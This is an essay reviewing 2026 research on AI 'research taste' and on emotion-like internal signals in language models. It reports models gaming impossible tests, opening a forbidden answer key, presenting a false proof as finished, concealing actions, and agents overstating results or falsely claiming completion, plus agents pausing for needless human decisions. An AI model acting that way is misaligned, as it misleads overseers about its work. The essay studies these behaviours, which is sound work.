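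Better calibration would also help the models avoid mistaking luck for progress. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to make this mistake. It also put several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through unless it hit a bug.

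One version of Claude Opus 5.0 had to produce at least 200,000 tokens of thinking and other text between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. It often wrote down numerical predictions and the results that would make it stop, much as Nanda advises human researchers to do. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. If the gain is real, explicit planning helped the model make some decisions that a researcher might leave to unease or frustration.

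### What quick feedback hides

TasteVal's tasks come unusually close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning good intuitions. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and the score shown to the model as it works predicts the hidden final score well. A model can therefore recover from a poor first idea by trying a few others.

To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts still had their scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people working under the same conditions. But a drop of roughly half is what one would expect if models rely heavily on feedback on their progress.

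The test also doesn't measure how well models make two of the hardest decisions in research, whether to start a project and whether to continue it, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and each attempt continued until its budget ran out.

The models also didn't need a radically new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted, and it classified none as having a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent any new components either. Of their solutions, 72 per cent combined existing methods, 20 per cent tuned a known one and 8 per cent modified part of one. The AI company Prime Intellect had models compete to improve a score without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

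### Ranking ideas before trying them

A model in TasteVal can learn from its last experiment before choosing the next. In rTaste, also from October 2026, Kanke tested how models choose experiments before any results exist. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of copies. Each time, the model proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked the five. Other agents then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank.

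The models proposed 415 experiments. Three AI auditors and two AI novelty judges rated 194 of them as sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that AI reviewers thought few researchers would have thought of. Many of the 194 were obvious next steps. On one paper, for example, all eight attempts by the four larger models began by proposing the same check of a mathematical argument.

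The rankings were less useful. A model's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick from five. But this was only 3 percentage points better than taking the experiment the model had written down first, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15. Models tended to write their most obvious idea first and then rank the five in roughly the order they had written them.

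The models may still have had some taste in choosing between experiments. The ideas the models produce first may be the better ones, in which case the order of writing already reflects some judgement. But there is no sign that comparing the five experiments improved the choice. The models also had the information that all five would run, so a bad ranking had no consequences for them.

Kanke scored the forecasts by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.49 if it fails, so lower is better. The models averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who always gave the average pass rate from the other papers, so they had some ability to predict which experiments would pass.

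But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written proposals, made about equally good forecasts. If designing an experiment had given the model a useful hunch beyond what it wrote down, its forecasts should have been better than the copy's. Perhaps there was no such hunch, or perhaps the proposals already contained everything useful because they had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out.

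All of these ratings came from AI systems, and the auditors had already seen an experiment's results when they judged its value. Kanke also didn't have human researchers rank their own ideas for comparison. Human researchers might do no better, given how poorly experts agree about which untested proposals are good.

### Predicting where a field will go

*IdeaTaste*, from November 2026, tests an even earlier decision. Six models searched the scientific literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues then compared the proposals with what people in the same areas published in 2026.

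The models reached about 26 per cent of the human level at matching the literature that the new papers cited, and 18 per cent at matching their ideas. The human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another, which for ideas is only 11 to 14 per cent, depending on the area. The models' score for ideas therefore means a match of roughly 2 per cent, not that 18 per cent of their proposals were good.

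The models did better at finding a field's problems than its solutions. One human team, for example, retrained part of a network so that it would need fewer slow transfers from memory. A model working on the same problem proposed leaving the network unchanged and predicting which parts it would need next. That may be a good idea, but it counts as a different approach. Human papers also share problems more often than approaches, but that explains only part of the gap.

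Agreement with a research community is a doubtful measure of research judgement. People publishing in August 2026 could respond to results from that spring, while the models could only search material from 2025 or earlier. Llama 4 Scout, the model that best matched the community's ideas, also got the lowest ratings from human experts, which would be very odd if matching measured good judgement.

The expert ratings are better evidence. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. On a 0–100 scale, the proposals averaged 58 for presentation, compared with 63 for the papers, but only 50 for expected success, compared with 71. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest on expected success, so they were probably not good ideas that the community had overlooked.

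The comparison itself may explain some of this gap. The human papers describe finished, published research, which excludes ideas that failed early. The reviewers also recognised 86 per cent of the AI proposals as AI-written, which could have lowered those proposals' scores, although they mistook 39 per cent of the human papers for AI-written work.

### Why the three tests disagree

Models look excellent on TasteVal, mediocre at choosing on rTaste, and poor on IdeaTaste, mainly because the three measure different decisions. In TasteVal, the model has a fixed problem and gets many rounds of feedback. In rTaste, it starts from a paper and must commit before seeing any results. In IdeaTaste, it chooses from a whole field and never runs an experiment. Human experts also tend to judge better where they get quick, clear feedback.

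But the tests also used different models. IdeaTaste's six models were mostly smaller or older, and none was among the top scorers in TasteVal. Opus 5.5 might write much better proposals than Llama 4 Scout. In rTaste, however, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were among the models whose rankings Kanke could not show to be useful, so weak models can't explain the whole difference. The scoring also differs, since TasteVal uses a measured result, rTaste uses the opinions of other AI systems, and IdeaTaste mainly uses resemblance to human work. None of the three tests measures whether a model can choose a problem that proves important ten years later.

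### Teaching taste from citations

Good judgement of problems is hard to learn from one's own few projects, but a model might learn it from everyone else's. In March 2026, Tong, Li and colleagues tried this in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, using 2.1 million papers. They made about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to read both titles and abstracts, reason about them and pick the more cited paper.

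They tested each pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times. Someone who guessed independently each time would score 25 per cent. Training raised the best model from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, about level with the much larger GPT-5.4 at 81.6. The trained model scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, which came out after the period its training covered. It also got better at predicting which conference papers reviewers would prefer. It still improved when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, so it had learned more than which authors are famous.

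This is good evidence that a model can learn what a research community values. It is weaker evidence that a model can choose research, because an abstract normally includes the findings, and the biologist has to choose before she has any. A model trained on citations could also learn to favour popular research directions that are mistaken.

Tong and colleagues then used one of their trained judges to train another model to propose research ideas. The model wrote several proposals at a time, the judge compared them in pairs, and each proposal's share of wins became its reward. Three large language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. When an untrained judge supplied the rewards, the figure was still 73.0 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the judge's learning from citations. It may have come from the model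 learning to write what language models like. No one tried any of the ideas, and Si and colleagues' experiment showed that ideas can become much less appealing once someone tries them.

### Teaching taste from results

AI systems learn to judge research ideas better from past results than from which ideas were popular. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked 25 experts to predict which of two ideas in language processing would do better on standard tests. The experts were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results and able to look up papers was right 64 per cent of the time.

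*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) showed that a much smaller model can learn the same skill. The researchers built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, removed the results from the descriptions and trained models with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to pick the winner. The best model was right on 77.1 per cent of pairs, whichever idea came first, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without such training. Before training, the same small model did no better than guessing.

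This model learned from thousands of outcomes to give a quick verdict without reasons. That makes the verdict an affect-like signal as defined earlier, although nothing suggests that the model felt anything. Versions trained to reason before answering did worse, scoring between 69 and 73 per cent. One of them stopped producing coherent reasoning partway through training and still reached 72.7 per cent. For these models, then, good choices didn't depend on writing out reasons.

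The advantage shrank in unfamiliar fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. There, the model that gave no reasons scored 45.7 per cent, about the same as GPT-5. The best version trained to reason scored 49.1 per cent, though its written reasons had often become superficial. Learned judgement seems to work best on ideas like those in the training data, which is also the main limit on a scientist's hunches. Those data also leave out most failures, because leaderboards list ideas that somebody thought worth publishing.

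### Inventing a method

These forecasting models choose between ideas that someone else supplied, but a researcher on an open problem must also come up with the ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could do this. They asked the agents to invent a technique that would improve a model as much as a technique human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the published technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

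GPT-5.6 Sol made the best attempt, but it achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models with prior knowledge of the human method got further but still didn't fully solve the task, so a lack of ideas can't have been the only difficulty.

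The test is hard because it compares agents with one human success chosen in hindsight, and most human researchers with the same budget might not have found that method either. But it shows that a model can be very good at choosing the next experiment and still not come up with an important new method.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for language model use, and additional money for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' write-ups, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

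The agents did all the programming without help, and they proposed directions much like those the original researchers had taken. Their judgement failed later, when they tested the ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

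Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. In dozens of rounds, an agent's own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. They finished with hours left and more than half of their language-model budget unspent, even though their papers still fell short of the agents' own standard.

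A human researcher in this position might have felt frustrated enough to start again. The agents had the information that such frustration would carry, that the work was going badly and small repairs weren't helping, but it didn't make them reconsider the plan. In Herbert Simon's terms, they lacked an effective interrupt.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way. However, a second agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all the same failures on one of the papers. Opus 5.5 came out later, and its TasteVal result suggests it might do better, at least at choosing experiments.

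### Giving up after one bad result

Agon is an automated research system that runs many projects at once, with different agents proposing ideas, running experiments and checking one another's work. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure it calls "premature abandonment", in which an agent concludes that an idea can't work because the first experiment gave a negative result. An experienced researcher would suspect a bug, because first attempts often fail for trivial reasons.

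Sun and colleagues blame a lack of motivation. They compare the agent with a cat that spends twenty days trying to get into a locked food container without understanding the lock. They also report that after several failures, agents sometimes stopped to wait for an unnecessary human decision, or announced that it was time to write the paper before key experiments were finished.

Sun and colleagues observed these failures while running the system, but they don't count how often each occurred. They also suggest that the agent has never experienced how often first attempts fail, and they don't separate this explanation from the first. Such inexperience would be a problem with the agent's estimates, and could make it quit even if it had as much drive as the cat.

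Suppose an agent gives an idea a 50 per cent chance of being right, and the first experiment fails. If the agent knows that bugs and bad settings make first experiments fail 80 per cent of the time even when the idea is right, it should lower the odds from 1 to 0.8, which is a 44 per cent chance. A second agent that wrongly thinks this happens only 10 per cent of the time would lower the odds to 0.1, or a 9 per cent chance. If another idea has a 30 per cent chance of being right, the first agent should stay with the original idea and the second should switch, only because they have different beliefs about how often bugs and bad settings cause failures.

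Lack of experience is one possible cause of poor estimates, and another example from Sun and colleagues fits it well. When an agent started a job that should take five hours, it didn't check on it until five hours later, even if the program had crashed in the first five seconds. A person who had run a few such jobs would have checked after five minutes. Knowing when programs usually crash would help the agent much more here than extra motivation.

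An agent that lacked drive would still give the idea a 44 per cent chance, but would stop even with nothing better to do. Researchers could check for this by asking for a probability each time an agent is about to quit, and by telling some agents how often first attempts fail. If the agents with that information carry on, the problem was mostly poor estimates, but if they give sensible probabilities and still quit, they are missing something closer to drive.

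The behaviour of Kirgis and colleagues' agents is the best evidence that estimates aren't the whole problem. The agents stopped with money and time left, even though their papers didn't meet their own standard. They should have used what was left to try another approach if they thought the current one was hopeless, or to continue with it if they thought it was promising. But they also ignored instructions about exploration time and paper length, so they may simply have lost track of instructions and resources over a long task.

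Simply making agents more persistent could also backfire. Sun and colleagues saw agents keep training with the same method and settings, round after round, despite mediocre results. They also saw agents announce success after a quick trial, or because a training measure had improved even though the robot still failed every task. Like the biologist, such an agent needs to judge how informative each failure is, rather than become more enthusiastic.

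Some persistence can come from outside the model. TasteVal continues each attempt until the budget runs out, and 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's attempts were still finding improvements after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21 per cent for the older GPT-5. It is less clear whether outside checks are enough in Agon, because Sun and colleagues list premature abandonment both as something a second, critical agent can fix and as something no agent in the system can notice.

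### Good choices without a designed emotion

TasteVal is strong evidence that developers don't have to build an emotion into an AI system before it can choose experiments well. Opus 5.5 has no built-in emotion and no body, yet it outperformed experienced people. This is stronger evidence than AlphaGo's success, because the rules of a game don't set the possible experiments. But the result covers only decisions with quick feedback. The agents did worse on open-ended questions, where scientists say they rely most on feeling, and nobody has tested whether something like an emotion would have helped them.

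The result also doesn't show that good choosers can do without affect-like signals. Mule and colleagues' best model had learned to produce one, and Opus 5.5 may use something similar when it chooses among the experiments it could describe. Language models learn from human writing, including accounts of excitement, doubt and frustration, and are then rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Either kind of training could have produced a functional analogue of emotion that no one designed. We can't tell from test scores whether that happened, because models with and without such a state could make the same choices.

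## Do AI models have internal signals like hope or frustration, and do these improve their choices?

In 2026, several groups found internal signals in language models that resemble desperation, satisfaction or a sense of being on the right track. Altering some of these signals changed what the models did. These findings are good evidence that such signals exist and can influence behaviour, but there is almost no evidence that they improve a model's choices, especially its choices about research.

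### Finding emotion vectors

As a language model reads or writes, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers called activations. A direction in the space of these numbers often corresponds to a concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that correspond to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

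They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations:

emotion vector = average activation for one emotion's stories − average activation across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. They also removed the main patterns they found in emotionally neutral text.

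The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentions taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to a dangerous level, even if the rest of the message stays the same. The vectors also differ mainly in pleasantness and arousal, the two dimensions of affect. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a simple analysis of the emotion words might show the same pattern. The pattern is evidence that the model has learned how emotions relate to each other, which it could do without having emotions itself.

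The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the current or next few words. If the model writes about a frightened character, they represent the character's fear. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that would amount to a mood, although the model can still use the activations from earlier text. Conviction has to survive weeks of setbacks, so the model would need to rebuild anything like it from that text.

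### Steering preferences and cheating

To find out whether a vector affects behaviour, researchers add it to the model's activations, which is called steering:

steered activation = original activation + strength × emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector and to reject those that activated "hostile". They then used these vectors to steer the model as it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would now be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" steering and 15 per cent with "hostile" steering.

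This is the experiment closest to choosing a project by feel, and it shows that the signal can drive a choice. But steering changed the model's preferences without changing anything about the activities, much as sunny weather might make someone like a project more. The experiment also doesn't show that the vectors lead to good choices without steering, because there was no right answer about which activity to prefer.

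The reward hacking experiments used programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a task in which the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. The model then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The vector's activity fell once the tests passed.

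Steering the model towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, and steering it towards "calm" made it cheat less. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in cheating from 5 to 70 per cent for "desperate". Those figures compare the two extremes of the steering, so they overstate the effect of adding desperation to an unsteered model. When steered away from "calm", the model wrote outbursts in capital letters as it cheated. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes looked composed.

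In these tasks, the rising "desperate" signal was accurate, because the model was making no progress. In Carver and Scheier's theory, frustration similarly signals that progress is too slow. An accurate signal of failure improves choices only if it leads to a sensible response, and here the model did not report that nobody could meet the requirements, as a good researcher would have.

### Satisfaction with a wrong proof

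In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model tried to prove something that couldn't be proved. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes what happened to the emotion vectors in four phases.

"Desperate" rose while the model was making genuine attempts and fell when the model settled on the trivial route of defining the free variables as zero. It rose again briefly when the model doubted that this would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then replaced it as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof as finished.

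This looks a lot like a false insight, such as the strong Ahas people had about wrong answers to trap anagrams. In both cases, the positive signal came with having an answer, whether or not it was right. But unlike the anagram solvers, who had no reason to suspect a trap, the model had swapped a hard problem for an easy one and then briefly showed doubt about the swap. Its case was closer to that of a mathematician who keeps weakening a claim until she can prove it, then feels relieved and forgets that it isn't the claim she started with. A researcher who took relief as a signal to stop looking for problems would stop in the second phase, when she most needed to check.

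This is one episode, and nobody altered the vectors to see whether the proof would change. The satisfaction may have had no effect on the model's decision to present the proof.

### Emotions or situations?

Peiris, a cosmologist, suspects that the vectors reflect the model's situation rather than emotions. On this account, the model represents features such as how many options it has left, whether anyone is watching and whether it can undo its actions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotional stories pick up part of this information. "Desperate" would then mean something like "under pressure with no way forward". Steering would still work, but only because the vector is a rough substitute for the representation that drives behaviour.

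Peiris thinks the wrong proof supports this account, because satisfaction makes little sense when nothing has been achieved. This argument is not very convincing, because people's feelings depend on what they believe they have achieved, and they are often satisfied with wrong answers.

Other evidence in the system card is better. Steering with either "paranoia" or "perfectionist" made the model stop and think before destructive actions, although the first is an emotional state and the second a personality trait. Pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely and unpleasant ones made them less likely, but in the impossible tasks an unpleasant emotion came before cheating. A defender of functional emotions can say that different unpleasant emotions have different effects, as fear and anger do in people. Peiris objects that this makes the emotional account hard to refute, but an account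 that can describe a new situation to fit each result is also hard to refute.

The system card also complicates the earlier finding about preferences. Across several models, the emotion vectors' activity on preferred tasks correlated consistently with arousal (0.35 to 0.43), but its correlation with pleasantness ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Models may therefore prefer tasks that engage them, rather than tasks associated with pleasure.

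Peiris proposes deciding between the two accounts by using a second tool on the same episodes, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features without starting from a list of emotions. Anthropic used this tool on episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. It found active features for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but did not report emotion vectors for those episodes. The emotional account remains possible if the emotion vectors follow the same pattern as the concealment features. If they are flat, something else drives the concealment.

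Peiris also wants the reverse comparison for failed tasks. If features linked to reward hacking become active before "desperate" does, or at the same time, Peiris would consider desperation a by-product. Timing alone wouldn't prove that, because an early feature could produce desperation, which could then contribute to the cheating. Changing "desperate" while holding those features fixed would be more informative.

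For research judgement, an unexplained summary such as "no way forward" would count as an affect-like signal if it guided the model's choices, whether or not "desperate" was a good name for it.

### What the signals lack

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, 2026) accept that Claude can detect what is emotionally significant in a situation, but argue that emotions also reorganise how a person thinks. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see nothing comparable in Claude, because its computation has the same structure each time it produces a piece of text. Brain scans also show no consistent pattern for each human emotion, so they think a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a concept of fear than fear itself.

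Their argument about computation is strongest for a single step. But an agent takes thousands of steps, and a signal that made it drop an idea early or keep returning to it would change how it divides its effort. That is closer to the reorganisation they ask for, and some of the evidence on backtracking suggests that it happens.

The philosopher Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, asks whether models have anything that works like pleasure or displeasure. The states found so far range from positive to negative, vary in strength and respond to suitable events. But preferences, beliefs about value, or a representation of someone else's feelings could also have these properties. Pleasure should make a system seek more of something and displeasure should make it seek less, though steering Claude with either the "happy" or the "sad" emotion vector made it less likely to blackmail someone in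 a test scenario. The model also uses the same emotion vectors for the user's emotions and its own, so they aren't specific to the model.

Williams finds better evidence of avoidance in *AI Wellbeing* (2026), in which Ren and colleagues gave models a way to end a conversation. Models were more likely to end the kinds of conversation that they tended to say made them less happy. But this link was much stronger in some models than in others, and the models may have ended those conversations because they had learned that the topics were inappropriate.

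Williams also points out that a chess player can track how well a game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. This is a good objection to calling such tracking an emotion. But a researcher deciding whether to continue a project may only need to track how well it is going.

### A sense of being on the right track

Two studies looked for that kind of signal. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained small models to find their way through a maze described in text. The squares contained emoji with no obvious good or bad associations. One kind of square earned a reward, another a penalty, and the third a smaller penalty. The directions in the model's activations associated with rewarded and punished moves were nearly opposite, like the two ends of one scale.

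When Han and colleagues steered a model towards the punished end of the scale while it answered ordinary questions, it became less confident, backtracked more and refused more requests. Steering towards the rewarded end had the opposite effects. The same directions worked in models never trained on the maze, so the training had apparently used a scale the models already had. Han and colleagues call this scale functional welfare, an estimate of how well things are going for the system relative to its goals.

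Confidence and backtracking moved together, as one would expect if a model used such an estimate to decide whether to carry on. But more backtracking isn't necessarily better, since the steered models sometimes fell into loops of doubting and restarting reasonable steps. There is also little evidence here of foresight. Williams notes that on school maths problems, Han and colleagues measured the signal just after telling the model whether its answer was right.

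Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a similar signal that appears before the outcome is known. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write conversations in which a player has to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. They ran these conversations through Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the first paragraph after the player had worked out the rule, they compared Qwen's activations just before and just after the dash. The difference gave them a "value axis", named after the value function in reinforcement learning.

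On 455 competition maths questions, this signal was higher when the model was about to say that its answer was correct, and it dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering showed that the relation was causal, since raising the signal made the model more confident and less likely to backtrack, and lowering it did the reverse.

It is less clear how well the signal tracks real success. Jiang and colleagues compared correct programs with altered versions of them, and the signal was usually higher for the originals. It separated them best from versions with shuffled lines, by about one standard deviation, and next best, by 0.69, from versions with every variable name cut to a single letter, which still work. It was worse at separating them from versions with real bugs, which looked normal. So the signal seems to respond partly to how natural a program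 looks, much as people's hunches respond to how easily they can read the words.

Training can also attach the signal to something irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 models to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from lists. After training, the signal was highest for the preferred word in 36 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent. When they told some of these models to name parts of a program with their preferred word, the models wrote fewer comments and explained less, as they had when steered towards confidence, even though the word had nothing to do with whether the program worked. A research agent could acquire false confidence in the same way, by associating a favourite method with reward.

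### How well do agents know whether they will succeed?

On short questions, models have some information about whether they will succeed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anum Afzal and colleagues, which found that before a model finishes reasoning, its activations contain information about whether it will reach the right answer. Jhaveri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that larger models are fairly well calibrated about which questions they can answer.

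A model with that information inside it may still state the wrong confidence. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues asked the model whether each of 400 unfinished maths solutions would reach the correct answer. Steering changed its replies even though the solutions stayed the same. Suppose that 60 per cent of such solutions succeed and the model's average confidence matches that rate. If steering raises its confidence to 80 per cent, the model becomes overconfident by 20 points without any new evidence.

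There is less evidence about long research projects, and it is less encouraging. Kanke's models had some ability to forecast small experiments, but Epoch AI's and Agon's agents sometimes claimed more success than they had achieved. Nobody appears to have asked agents for their chance of success at regular intervals during projects lasting several days, then checked those forecasts across many projects. Without such a test, it is hard to say whether an agent's confidence is useful for deciding when to stop.

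### What repeated rejection does

Steering produces unusually strong signals, but models can also express frustration without it. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable number puzzles and kept telling them their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Some replies broke down into apologies, capital letters and rows of sad faces. Google's Gemini models also showed signs of distress, but other companies' models rarely did.

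Jhaveri and colleagues cite this as evidence that frustration makes Gemma perform worse. Gemma's replies to the impossible puzzles do deteriorate, and some become incoherent, but these puzzles can't show that frustration makes it perform worse, because no answer to them could have been right.

Soligo and colleagues then used 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to train Gemma to prefer the calm ones. The share of replies showing strong frustration fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and the model's internal signs of negative emotion fell too. Its scores on tests of maths, science and reasoning didn't drop, so it evidently didn't need frustration for those tests. But the tests mostly involve answering one question at a time, and frustration is supposed to be useful after several failures, when it might be time to try something else.

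Jhaveri and colleagues then tested how rejection affects Gemma's behaviour. They gave it either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then a chance to break a rule, falsely claim success, agree with a false statement or quit. Gemma misbehaved 49 per cent of the time after neutral replies and 65 per cent of the time after rejections. Almost all of the increase came from Gemma opening an answer key it had been told not to read.

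Internal measures of frustration and desperation helped to predict misbehaviour. An increase of one standard deviation in either was associated with about 31 per cent higher odds of misbehaviour, whereas the frustration visible in the model's writing did not predict it. However, when Jhaveri and colleagues steered Gemma towards desperation, misbehaviour fell slightly, by about as much as when they steered it in a random direction. The steering was weak, so this doesn't rule out a causal role, but the evidence for one comes mainly from other models. Rejection also didn't make Gemma worse at correcting errors in arithmetic.

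They then tried five kinds of extra training. The first three used Gemma's own correct solutions to maths problems, retold in a calm or neutral tone. Two of these also included practice at reviewing work and fixing planted errors. The fourth gave the model a joyful character, and the fifth used documents that described failure in a more positive way. The table shows how each trained model differed from the original. They measured frustration and misbehaviour by having all the models continue the same conversations, each with seven rejections.

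| Extra training | Frustration (0–10 scale) | Misbehaviour (percentage points) | Errors repaired (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions with review practice | −1.5 | −18.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions with review practice | −0.7 | −16.3 | About the same |
| Calm solutions without review practice | −0.8 | −11.7 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful character | −2.0 | −29.2 | −5.2 |
| Positive documents about failure | −1.2 | −39.1 | −22.7 |

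The first row shows that a calmer Gemma can repair more mistakes, provided that it also practises reviewing its work. If frustration were what made Gemma look for mistakes, the calmer version should have repaired fewer, so practice mattered more than frustration for this narrow skill.

The last two rows are more worrying. Most of the drop in misbehaviour was general, since the trained models also behaved better after neutral replies. Only the joyful character and the positive documents clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour caused by rejection, and both made the model worse at correcting errors. Perhaps a model that reacts less to failure is also less likely to detect it. But Jhaveri and colleagues ran each of these two kinds of training only once, on one model, and the two may have impaired error correction for unrelated reasons.

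### Would choices get worse without the signal?

To show that a signal improves choices, researchers would have to remove it and see whether the choices get worse. Williams describes a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues that removed such a signal. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that tracked which tasks the model preferred. Steering along it changed the model's choices, but removing it left its ordinary choices almost unchanged. The same steering had no effect in a larger Qwen model. So a signal can change choices when researchers amplify it, yet be unnecessary for the choices a model normally makes. The model may also have carried the same information elsewhere. Because the choices were preferences, with no correct answers, the study couldn't have shown whether the signal improved them.

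None of these studies measured whether an internal signal helped a model choose a research problem, pick an experiment or stop at the right time. A direct test could give three groups of research agents a fixed computing budget and several lines of work, only some of which can succeed. The first group would run normally. Researchers would remove the value signal from the second group and, as a control in case any interference does harm, a random direction of the same size from the third. If the normal agents found more of the successes than both other groups, the signal would be helping.

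## What follows for training AI to do alignment research?

Developers can train an agent's research judgement without knowing whether it has anything like a hunch. Training strengthens whatever leads the agent to choices that score well, so its judgement can only be as good as the scores. In alignment research, developers can score some choices fairly reliably within hours, but for others they may get no reliable evidence until a dangerous model is already in use.

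### When feedback arrives on one project

Suppose an agent is developing a method for detecting when a model misreports its own behaviour, for example by saying that it has finished a task when it hasn't. Models already make such false claims. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29 per cent of samples.

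The agent can test its detector on cases with a known answer. It compares a record of what a model did with what the model reported, then counts how many false reports the detector catches and how many honest ones it flags by mistake. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method, called introspection adapters, which trains a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples).

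| Feedback on the detector | When it arrives | Choices it can help to train |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score from one short training run | Within a few hours | Which variant to try next |
| Score of the best variant on a benchmark the agent never saw | Two to five days | Which kinds of method tend to work |
| Another team's attempt to repeat the result | Months | Which results are solid enough to build on |
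| Citations from other researchers | Years | What the field finds useful |
| A test on a much stronger model | When that model exists, perhaps too late | Whether this was the right way to approach the problem |

The first two timings match experiments at Anthropic with automated researchers, and the others are rough estimates. In a year, an agent could see thousands of scores from short runs, a few replications and perhaps one test on a much stronger model. Kahneman and Klein argue that intuition can be trusted when cues are reliable and feedback is quick and clear. These conditions hold well for choosing the next variant, but hardly at all for judging whether the detector will work on stronger models, which is its main purpose.

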